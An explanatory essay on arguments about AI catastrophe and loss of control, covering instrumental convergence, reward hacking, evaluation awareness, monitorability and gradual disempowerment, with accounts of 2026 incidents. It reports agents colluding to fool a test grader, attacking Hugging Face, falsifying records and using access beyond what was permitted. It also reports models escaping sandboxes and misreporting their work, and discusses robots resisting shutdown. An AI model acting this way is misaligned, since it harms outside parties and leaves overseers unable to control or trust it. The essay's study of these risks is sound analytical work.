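In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while it was off. Bostrom developed this into a general theory in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis) and that most goals lead to the same intermediate aims (instrumental convergence). In his best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth, and everyone on it, into paperclips. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak because doing so serves its goals, and stops once it is strong enough to overcome human opposition.

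Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not intervene soon and aggressively.

Few people who accept the premises are that sure of the conclusion. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split a similar argument into six stages and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

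| Stage | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build and afford machines that plan and act with advanced abilities | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

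The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised it to more than 10%. Yudkowsky distrusts this method because splitting any prediction into enough stages makes it look unlikely. Soares reviewed the estimate and gave a much higher one because he thought several stages were close to certain. The method does show where people disagree. Changing only the third estimate from 40% to 90% would give about 12%, so reaching MIRI's figure requires near-certainty at almost every stage.

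### Whether ability brings power

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the first premise the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the line that led to us. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. Only about a thousand mountain gorillas are left. People cleared their forests for farmland, and few of them had anything against the gorillas. In a 2023 statement to the US Senate, Russell described his research problem as how to keep power, forever, over entities that will become more powerful than us.

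Narayanan and Kapoor think this argument confuses ability with power, the capacity to change one's surroundings. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that people are powerful mainly because of their technology. Human brains have hardly changed since everyone lived by hunting and gathering, but our tools and knowledge have. AI would add to those tools, so people who use it would become more powerful too. A very able machine has no power if it can't act on anything, and its owners can limit its access, monitor it and audit it, as they already do with employees.

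This is a good objection to treating intelligence as magic, but an able machine could itself accumulate tools and knowledge. In another statement to the Senate in 2023, Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, listed "strategizing about how to gain power in the larger world" among the tasks that engineers might eventually automate. A machine could also gain access by breaking into computers or persuading the people who guard them, and AI is already good at both. So the main question becomes whether people can keep the limits in place when the machine is better than they are at getting round them.

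### Whether an able machine would want power

The psychologist Steven Pinker says that people who fear AI project an "alpha-male psychology" onto the idea of intelligence. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and it doesn't include the goal of ruling others. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same point in 2019. People want to dominate because they evolved as social animals competing for rank. Orangutans, which are clever and mostly solitary, show much less of this drive, and nobody needs to build it into a machine.

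Pinker and LeCun largely agree with the orthogonality thesis here, because if intelligence doesn't bring particular goals with it, an intelligent machine could have any goal. The argument for alarm doesn't assume that machines have a drive to dominate. In a 2019 online debate with LeCun, Russell gave the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It has no survival instinct, but it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. LeCun answered that engineers would add safeguards to the robot's objective and correct them when they failed, much as lawmakers do with companies.

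A simple calculation shows why so many goals might favour staying switched on. Suppose a machine can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among n others. If its goal is a random ranking of all n + 1 outcomes, the chance that shutdown ranks highest is 1/(n + 1). With 99 other outcomes, only one goal in a hundred favours shutdown. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that in many settings, most goals make it best to keep options open.

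The argument is weakest in assuming that goals are chosen at random, since engineers do not choose them that way. Turner has also cautioned that his theorems describe perfectly optimal agents, which trained networks are not. Even assuming random goals, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found a weaker result than Bostrom's. In his analysis, rational agents lean towards keeping their desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later. He found no similar bias towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources.

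Russell's remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want. In a model he published with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot must decide whether to take an action that is worth +10 to a person if it is good and −10 if it is bad. If the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is good, acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the person decide, and the person allows the action only if it is good, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. So the robot has a reason not to disable its off switch.

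The robot loses its reason to defer once it is confident and the person makes mistakes. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the action is good and the person judges wrongly 5% of the time. Acting is then worth 9.8 and deferring about 9.4, so the robot does better by ignoring the person. A more capable machine will often be right to be confident, so the remedy works least well where people need it most, unless the machine also values human control for its own sake.

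### Whether engineers can choose a machine's goals

Engineers train a neural network by rewarding behaviour rather than writing a goal into it, and the network ends up with whatever tendencies earned the reward. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same three targets while catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

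That mistake was in the reward, but a correct reward can also produce the wrong goal. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported on a program that they had rewarded for reaching a coin, which during training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, and nothing in training had distinguished that goal from reaching the coin.

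Training can reward cheating even when a checker catches most cheats. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard task. It succeeds honestly in 20 and cheats in 200, and the checker catches 80% of the cheats. The other 40 cheats earn a reward, so two-thirds of the rewarded attempts are dishonest, and training reinforces whatever the rewarded attempts have in common. On an impossible task, every rewarded attempt is a cheat. Christiano argues that this is why models trained this way increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and why penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

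Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. But engineers, unlike evolution, can examine a model, test it and train it again. Today's language models are also far better at interpreting what people mean than the boat program was. Pinker finds it absurd that a machine could be clever enough to take over the planet yet fail to recognize that nobody wanted that many paperclips.

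The usual reply is that understanding a wish differs from acting on it. A con artist, for example, understands the victim's wishes very well. Until 2026 this reply was mostly philosophical.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July

The fullest account of the attack on Hugging Face is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, in which some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of them worked together on ways to fool the program that marked the test. About 700 joined the attack, seemingly more to learn how the marking worked than to steal answers.

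Agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task. Pinker had doubted that there would be such a gap between understanding and acting. Some agents also falsified records of what they had done. METR found such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. At least one agent judged the plan malicious and refused to take part.

The inquiry was limited in what it could establish. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, though METR says no unmarked removal mattered to its conclusions.

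Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that it was not driven by a view of people as obstacles to overcome or by an ambition to take over completely.

Those are major gaps. The attack is strong evidence that engineers do not reliably give agents the goals they intend, and that agents will seek unauthorized access when it helps with a task. It is much weaker evidence that agents will seek unlimited power, since these agents were trying to get a passing mark.

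Two writers with long experience of environmental scares draw a calmer lesson in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. They say that training had rewarded undetected cheating, that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards, and that every high-profile incident has come from tests meant to push models to their limits, like test flights of a new aircraft. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in publicly sold models with reasonable safeguards, and they expect more harm from people misusing AI. They also call the concept of misalignment incoherent, because people apply the word both to a model that obeys an order to make a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions.

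The word "alignment" does cover two problems, whose wishes a machine should follow and whether it follows them, but each makes sense separately. The comparison with test flights is a better objection, but this test went outside its bounds and involved Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. People who are alarmed also give the explanation that training rewarded cheating.

Other companies besides OpenAI have had incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it, so these cases may involve a false belief more than a bad goal. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, though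 its earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major companies.

### What companies and governments have measured since

In September OpenAI withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what the user had authorised without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

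This case supports both sides. Deception had increased from one model to the next, although OpenAI was trying to reduce it. But the company's tests detected the problem, and it abandoned a launch as a result.

Anthropic's results improved. In November it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model. Help Net Security reported that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, released earlier in the year. Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. thezvi tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, although he disputes another of the company's ratings. "Low" is still worse than the "very low" Anthropic gave before 1 September, when its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version raised the assessment of catastrophic risk because the summer's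 incidents had made the company less certain.

Good results are hard to interpret because the model may detect that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this lowers its confidence, but has published little about how it changes the model's behaviour.

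Tests could greatly understate how often a model misbehaves. In the worst case, a model would never misbehave when it suspects a test. If such a model suspects one 43% of the time and misbehaves in 3.1% of all scenarios, it misbehaves in 5.4% of those where it suspects nothing (0.031/0.57). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model suspected a test that often, the 5.4% would become 78% (0.031/0.04). This calculation is only an illustration, because the percentages come from different tests and a model that considers the possibility of a test may not act on it. Suspicion could also make a model behave worse. Claude's four intrusions happened when the testers had told it that nothing was real.

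The institute thinks oversight in general is getting harder. Its researchers track the properties that let people catch a model doing something wrong, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. In a letter that the prime minister quoted on 30 November, the institute said that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to control them, though it remained "highly uncertain" (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times).

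Even a real improvement in behaviour may not make a model safer. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts that in April Anthropic called an early Mythos model its best aligned so far, but also probably its greatest alignment risk. The company compared it with a skilled mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes climbers to more dangerous places. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often, but people trust it with work where each failure does fifty times the damage, the expected harm is five times as great.

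### Whether machines would act as one

Critics often object that alarmed writers imagine a single mind with a single plan. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI might consist of many separate services, each with a limited task and budget. One service could design a bridge and another check the design, and neither would have any reason to seek control of the world. If different companies own the machines, people could also use some of them to contain others.

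Companies have partly followed Drexler's plan by running many copies on separate tasks. But they also sell agents that work for long periods with few instructions, because customers want them. In July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be separate formed a group, divided up the work and followed a coordinator. Some risked their own scores to gather information for the others. Most had similar training and the same problem, which was enough for them to cooperate without sharing one mind. However, the refusal shows that copies don't always agree, and the alliance ended when the test did.

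The argument from competition does not depend on a single machine either. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, warns that companies will have reasons to replace people with AI and will come to depend on it. In a 2023 interview with Patel, Christiano described a future in which people have less and less reason to spend time earning money or fighting wars, because machines do both better. Anyone who kept people in charge of every decision would lose to rivals who let machines make some of them.

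Narayanan and Kapoor expect the opposite where mistakes are costly, because a company whose AI is out of control will lose customers and face lawsuits. That seems right for hospitals and airlines, but it is less reassuring about armies, whose mistakes fall mainly on other people, and about AI companies' own research, which few outsiders can see. Christiano, quoted in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, fears that if a developer built a powerful model and then waited, someone would steal the model or the techniques behind it.

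### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that he said Anthropic was racing to be first because it believed itself the only responsible laboratory. He also said that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he was open to a temporary ban on improving models' abilities. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

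People still working in the industry publicly agreed with him. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects their posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Turner, who proved the theorems about keeping options open and had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

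Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit the same week. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano said AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" to an acceptable level. By November he thought that building AI as fast as possible would make the chance of a takeover roughly even, though he stressed that no model or past record supports an exact number.

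He gave a similar estimate in 2023, when he told a podcast that the chance of doom might approach 50-50 shortly after AI reached human level (Fortune, 2023). At the time, he gave only a 15% chance that the kind of AI he had in mind would exist by 2030 (Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*). The events of 2026 seem to have changed his view of the timing far more than his view of the danger.

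Sceptics suspect the warnings are marketing, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But marketing is an unlikely motive for Coxon, who gave up his job, and it hardly explains why Hubinger would announce that his own team lacked a plan. The researchers could still be sincere and wrong. They know unpublished results, but they also share friends, reading and assumptions, so nine warnings in three days are far from nine independent judgements. Even researchers who agree about the danger differ over how it would come about. Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) warned of an irreversible loss of control and admitted that there was no consensus on how exactly such risks arise.

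### Losing control without a hostile machine

Suppose that the alarm about goals is mistaken, and every machine does what its owner asks. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could still lose control:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part.
2. AI will gradually replace people in those roles, because it is cheaper or better.
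3. So institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to correct them.
4. Each institution influences the others, so a loss of influence over one makes it harder to repair the rest.

Governments in rich countries get about half of their revenue from income taxes and social security contributions, most of which come from wages. They therefore have a direct interest in schools, health and jobs. Some states that rely on oil revenue need their citizens much less, and many of them give their citizens little say. A government that relied on taxes from data centres might likewise need its citizens less and give them little say.

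The public might not notice its share of income shrinking at first, because it could still be getting richer. Suppose the public earns 60% of a country's income and the owners of machines earn the rest. If the public's income grows by 2% a year and the owners' by 20%, then after twenty years the public is almost 50% richer but receives about 5.5% of the total. Lobbyists, newspapers and political parties could by then get much more money from the owners than from the public.

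The main objection is that voters could respond. They could tax the owners of machines, keep certain offices for people, and ask their own AI for advice. Norway has lived partly on oil for decades and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such measures could help, but they doubt that laws and votes alone would hold if economic pressure always worked against them. Their argument is harder to test than the argument about takeover, because no single event would refute it. It also assumes less. It requires only that machines become better and cheaper than people at most of what institutions need, not that they have strange goals or that an intelligence explosion occurs.

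### Power in the hands of the owners

The loss could also be quick and deliberate if a few people use machines to take power. In his statement to the Senate, Bengio called concentration of power a common risk factor. A single very capable AI could have great power, and so could an organization that kept control of one.

Would-be dictators have always needed people to help them, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI could remove this check. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with machines loyal to one person, a company could hide loyalties in systems it sells to governments, or a small group could keep the strongest models to itself.

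Better alignment would not stop people from using machines to seize power, and it could make things worse by giving the plotters the perfectly obedient army they lack. Rival companies and governments might restrain one another, but relying on that conflicts with the wish to end the race between them. Engineers could instead build machines that refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and Anthropic instructs Claude to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. But owners don't fully control a machine that can refuse them on so serious a matter, so this protection works only if engineers can give the machine the right goals.

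## Whether the date changes what we should do

People who are not alarmed about machines surpassing us often say it will happen only in the distant future, so there is nothing to worry about yet.

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, set out to show that most experts felt this way. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which is close to the usual one, and asked fellows of the AAAI, researchers honoured for a long record of contributions, when they thought we would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI sent the question to 193 fellows, and 80 replied. Nobody chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never".

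Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and took the answers as reassurance. Russell was one of the 80 and had chosen "more than 25 years". In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, accepted Etzioni's numbers but not his conclusion. Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom had asked both, and more than half of the highly cited researchers who answered him saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

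The two surveys hardly conflict on dates, either. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought we were more than 25 years away from an even chance of having even human-level machines. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, says that Dafoe and Russell compared the surveys in detail and found similar results, though Dafoe was an associate of the institute. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could equally have reported that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That claim goes too far, because Etzioni's form gave fellows no way to answer "probably, but perhaps never".

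Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over the next fifty or a hundred years, but not urgent. Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni's reasoning would also excuse us from worrying about climate change. Both sides expected a long wait, but they disagreed about whether a danger more than 25 years away deserves work now. Twenty-five years from the 2016 survey is 2041, one year before the median date for HLMI in the 2024 Expert Survey.

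### Overpopulation on Mars and an alien arrival

The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. In 2014, Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek had made the opposite comparison in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. If a superior alien civilisation told us it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, we would not just reply "call us when you get here". They thought the world was more or less doing that with AI.

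Each comparison assumes much of what it is meant to show. In Ng's, overpopulation on Mars would build up over generations, and settlers could track the population and respond as it grew. In Hawking's, the aliens would arrive all at once, on a date we already knew, with power we could not match. Ng's comparison is better if the danger from AI grows slowly and visibly, and Hawking's is better if it comes suddenly.

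AI differs from both overpopulation on Mars and the arrival of aliens because people are building it. Russell answered Ng in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. Russell's comparison fits better now than it would have in 2015, when Ng made his, because several companies now say that superintelligence is their goal. The people building AI can also change when it arrives, which nobody could do with the aliens.

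### What waiting requires

The argument for waiting needs more than a distant date:

1. Machines that could endanger us are many years away, and we know roughly how many.
2. Preparing for them takes less time than that.
3. A clear warning will come early enough for us to finish preparing.
4. So we lose nothing by waiting.

If we knew exactly when machines would surpass human abilities, we wouldn't need a warning. If that were 40 years away and preparation took 15, we could start preparing in 25 years. The less reliable the date, the more we would have to rely on a warning to know when to start.

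The two forecasters from the first section differ only on timing. The first gives a yearly chance of 2% and a median date about 40 years away, and the second gives 10% and about 8 years. If preparation takes 15 years and people start today, the first forecaster sees a 24% chance that the machines arrive before people finish, and the second sees a 71% chance. If people wait ten years to start, those chances rise to 36% and 84%. Waiting adds about 12 percentage points to each forecaster's estimate, although their median dates are more than thirty years apart. If preparation takes only five years, the same delay adds 15 points for the first forecaster and 35 for the second. The date matters more in that case, but waiting still adds risk even when the median date is 40 years away.

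#### Whether the date is reliable

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) collects cases of experts who misjudged progress in their own fields. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. The physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one. Ernest Rutherford, an eminent nuclear physicist, called energy from atoms "moonshine" in September 1933, and within 24 hours Leo Szilard had thought of the chain reaction.

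Yudkowsky's point holds even though experts have also expected some things too soon, including fusion power and, in Simon's case, AI. People say "fifty years" when they cannot see how to do something, and they may be no more able to see how two years before it happens than fifty years before. A reader of the essay compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. You expect twenty more rolls at the start, and you still expect twenty more just before the roll that shows a 1.

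Yudkowsky also once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. Someone who knows what will be impossible in thirty years should find that question easy, but the panel was silent before two of them answered. One named a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named high scores on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to.

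More recent forecasts have been no steadier. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes how forecasts moved much earlier at the start of that year and later again in the second half. The AI Futures Project's dates also moved later and then back to 2027. In The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, rejects the project's dates but says people must work now to keep AI serving human beings.

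#### Whether preparation fits in the time left

In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that people who wanted to prepare for advanced AI argued it could take years or decades. They wanted safety research, international agreement about which systems are too dangerous to build, and security good enough to stop rivals from stealing the strongest models. International agreement has taken that long before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. Wiener described the problem of giving machines the right purpose in 1960, and nobody has solved it.

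Technical work may go faster if it starts later. Yudkowsky estimated that a single computer science graduate in 2017 could do in a week what the whole research community could do with neural networks five years earlier. He used this to argue that AGI may be closer than it feels to the people working on it. But better tools would also help safety researchers, though they would help diplomats much less.

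Meanwhile, forecasts have shortened so much that timelines once called short are now often called long. Toner points out that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought that very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, and people with "long" ones did not expect it within 30. In 2016, one advocate wrote 8,500 words defending the claim that there was more than a 10% chance of it by 2036. Now Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, as an example of someone with long timelines, and his median date for fully automating remote work is 2045.

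A reader of Toner's post objected that this describes only people in technology circles. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they laughed and said not in their lifetimes. The objection does limit Toner's claim, and some of the surveys also gave later dates than Erdil's. But the 2024 survey's median date for HLMI was 18 years away, which would have counted as short in 2015.

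#### Whether a warning will come in time

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when it made them cough. When two of the three were actors pretending not to care, the real student reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because people hate to look foolish by panicking, so each of them watches the others, who are also trying to look calm. A fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, which makes it acceptable to leave. He argues that AGI will have no such alarm, only warning signs whose meaning people can always dispute.

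The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists warning signs that Etzioni later proposed, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas. He thought that by the time a machine passed the Turing test itself, it would be too late. But GPT-4.5 passed for a human in short typed chats in 2025, and there is still no car that can drive itself everywhere. Etzioni could reply that a five-minute chat is a weaker test than the one he meant, but Yudkowsky predicted this kind of disagreement over whether a warning sign has appeared.

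The attack on Hugging Face is the best candidate for an alarm so far, but it has only partly worked as one, since Christiano and the two writers in Breakthrough Journal drew opposite lessons from it. Yudkowsky was less right about embarrassment. He expected that calling AGI ten years away would become acceptable only very near the end, if at all. The heads of AI companies have been saying so for years, so either the end is near or he overestimated how much people fear looking foolish.

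Another reader of his essay suggested that people agree in advance on what they will do when a particular sign appears, since they respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Yudkowsky similarly proposes that anyone who wants to wait give a schedule of what people should start doing, and how long before the machines arrive. A sceptic who gives one has a plan that others can hold them to. The companies' safety policies are partial schedules, though the companies can rewrite them.

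### What early attention costs

Preparing early has drawbacks too. In the debate Toner describes, people with long timelines wanted to concentrate on harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, surveillance and poor working conditions. If attention is limited, the time legislators spend on superintelligence leaves them less time to deal with problems like a benefits system that wrongly accuses people of fraud.

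Warnings about an AI catastrophe don't seem to distract the public much from present harms. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with 10,800 people, some of whom read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe. The headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still worried them more. But the two concerns can compete for money and parliamentary time, which are limited. Some measures, such as outside testing and a duty to report incidents, address both. Others, such as research on controlling machines cleverer than us, do little for people AI is harming today.

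Early rules may also fit the wrong technology. The AI law that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted systems mainly by their intended use, and had no special rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. Legislators added such rules after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and passed the law in 2024. A law written for the AI of 1985 would have regulated programs made of hand-written rules, and almost none of it would be useful now.

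There is good reason to delay detailed rules, but training inspectors, agreeing on who may halt a dangerous project and building trust between governments would be useful for almost any kind of AI. The date affects which preparations come first. Someone who expects AGI in three years should work on securing and monitoring the models that exist, while someone who expects it in thirty has time to train a generation of researchers.

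Few people are certain enough about the date to prepare only for early AI or only for late AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a podcast interview that Wiblin summarises, says that broad uncertainty doesn't allow people to pick whichever date is most convenient. Ord wants governments to hedge against early AI and also to start on treaties and institutions that may take many years. Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, complains that people trying to prevent a catastrophe already put too much into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. A campaigner for a pause argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that a plan was probably too fragile if a small change in a forecast would overturn it. That seems right for a treaty or a pause, but less so for a student's decision about whether to spend five years on a doctorate.

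### Whether later is better

The only downside of a later date discussed so far is wasted preparation. But if machines would bring great benefits, people also lose out each year they wait. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which a patient may sensibly postpone while surgeons get better at it, but not indefinitely.

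About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.73%, die each year. Suppose, for simplicity, that a safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths and an unsafe one would kill everyone. If superintelligence were delayed by a year, 60 million more people would die, but researchers could use the year to reduce the chance of disaster. Each percentage point of reduction would save 82 million lives on average, so the delay would save lives overall only if it cut the chance of disaster by more than about 0.73 percentage points. The exact threshold is slightly lower, because people who die during the wait cannot also die in the disaster.

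How much safety research must achieve to justify a year's delay depends on how dangerous the machines are. If the chance of disaster is 50%, a year of research has to reduce it by about a seventieth. If it is 10%, the low end of Hinton's range, research has to reduce it by about a fourteenth. At 1% it has to remove nearly three-quarters of the danger, and at 0.5% no delay could be worthwhile on this count. People who are more alarmed should therefore be more willing to wait, as long as they think waiting helps. If a year of research doesn't reduce the danger, the delay only leads to more deaths.

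#### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom counts years of life instead of deaths. He assumes that an average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 with it if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching now gives a longer life on average when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. This holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to an average life, the limit would fall to 33%.

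He then lets people choose when to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, m₁ the yearly chance afterwards, p the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r the rate at which research shrinks p. His solution amounts to waiting for as long as

p > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and a risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, the right-hand side is about 19%. If the risk starts at 5%, it is best to launch at once; if it starts at 20%, the best wait is eight months, and at 50%, over nine years. The best wait is short when research is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

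These waits are too short because the model's death rate is too high. A yearly chance of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, or 205 million, more than three times the yearly total implied by Bostrom's own daily figure. An average of 40 more years of life is about right, but most of those deaths come late, when people now young grow old, so the death rate over the next few years matters far more for a short delay. With the actual rate of 0.73%, the limit falls from 19% to about 6%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 20% becomes nearly twelve years instead of eight months. The true figure is somewhat below twelve, since people alive today will die faster as they age.

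Some of Bostrom's refinements make the best launch date later, and others make it earlier. If people care less about the distant future, a very long life is worth less to them and they should wait longer. If life with superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, they should wait less. Old, sick and poor people gain more from an early launch than healthy young people do, so giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date earlier.

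#### What else to count

The simplified case gave a threshold of 0.73 percentage points. The table shows how it changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | A year's delay pays if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than |
|---|---|
| Safe superintelligence prevents every death | 0.73 points |
| There is only a one-in-three chance that it does | 0.24 points |
| Each person it saves gains 10 years, and each person a disaster kills loses 40 | 0.18 points |
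| A disaster also prevents ten future lives for each person now alive | 0.07 points |
| Future lives count as much as Bostrom estimated in 2013 | Less than a millionth of a point |

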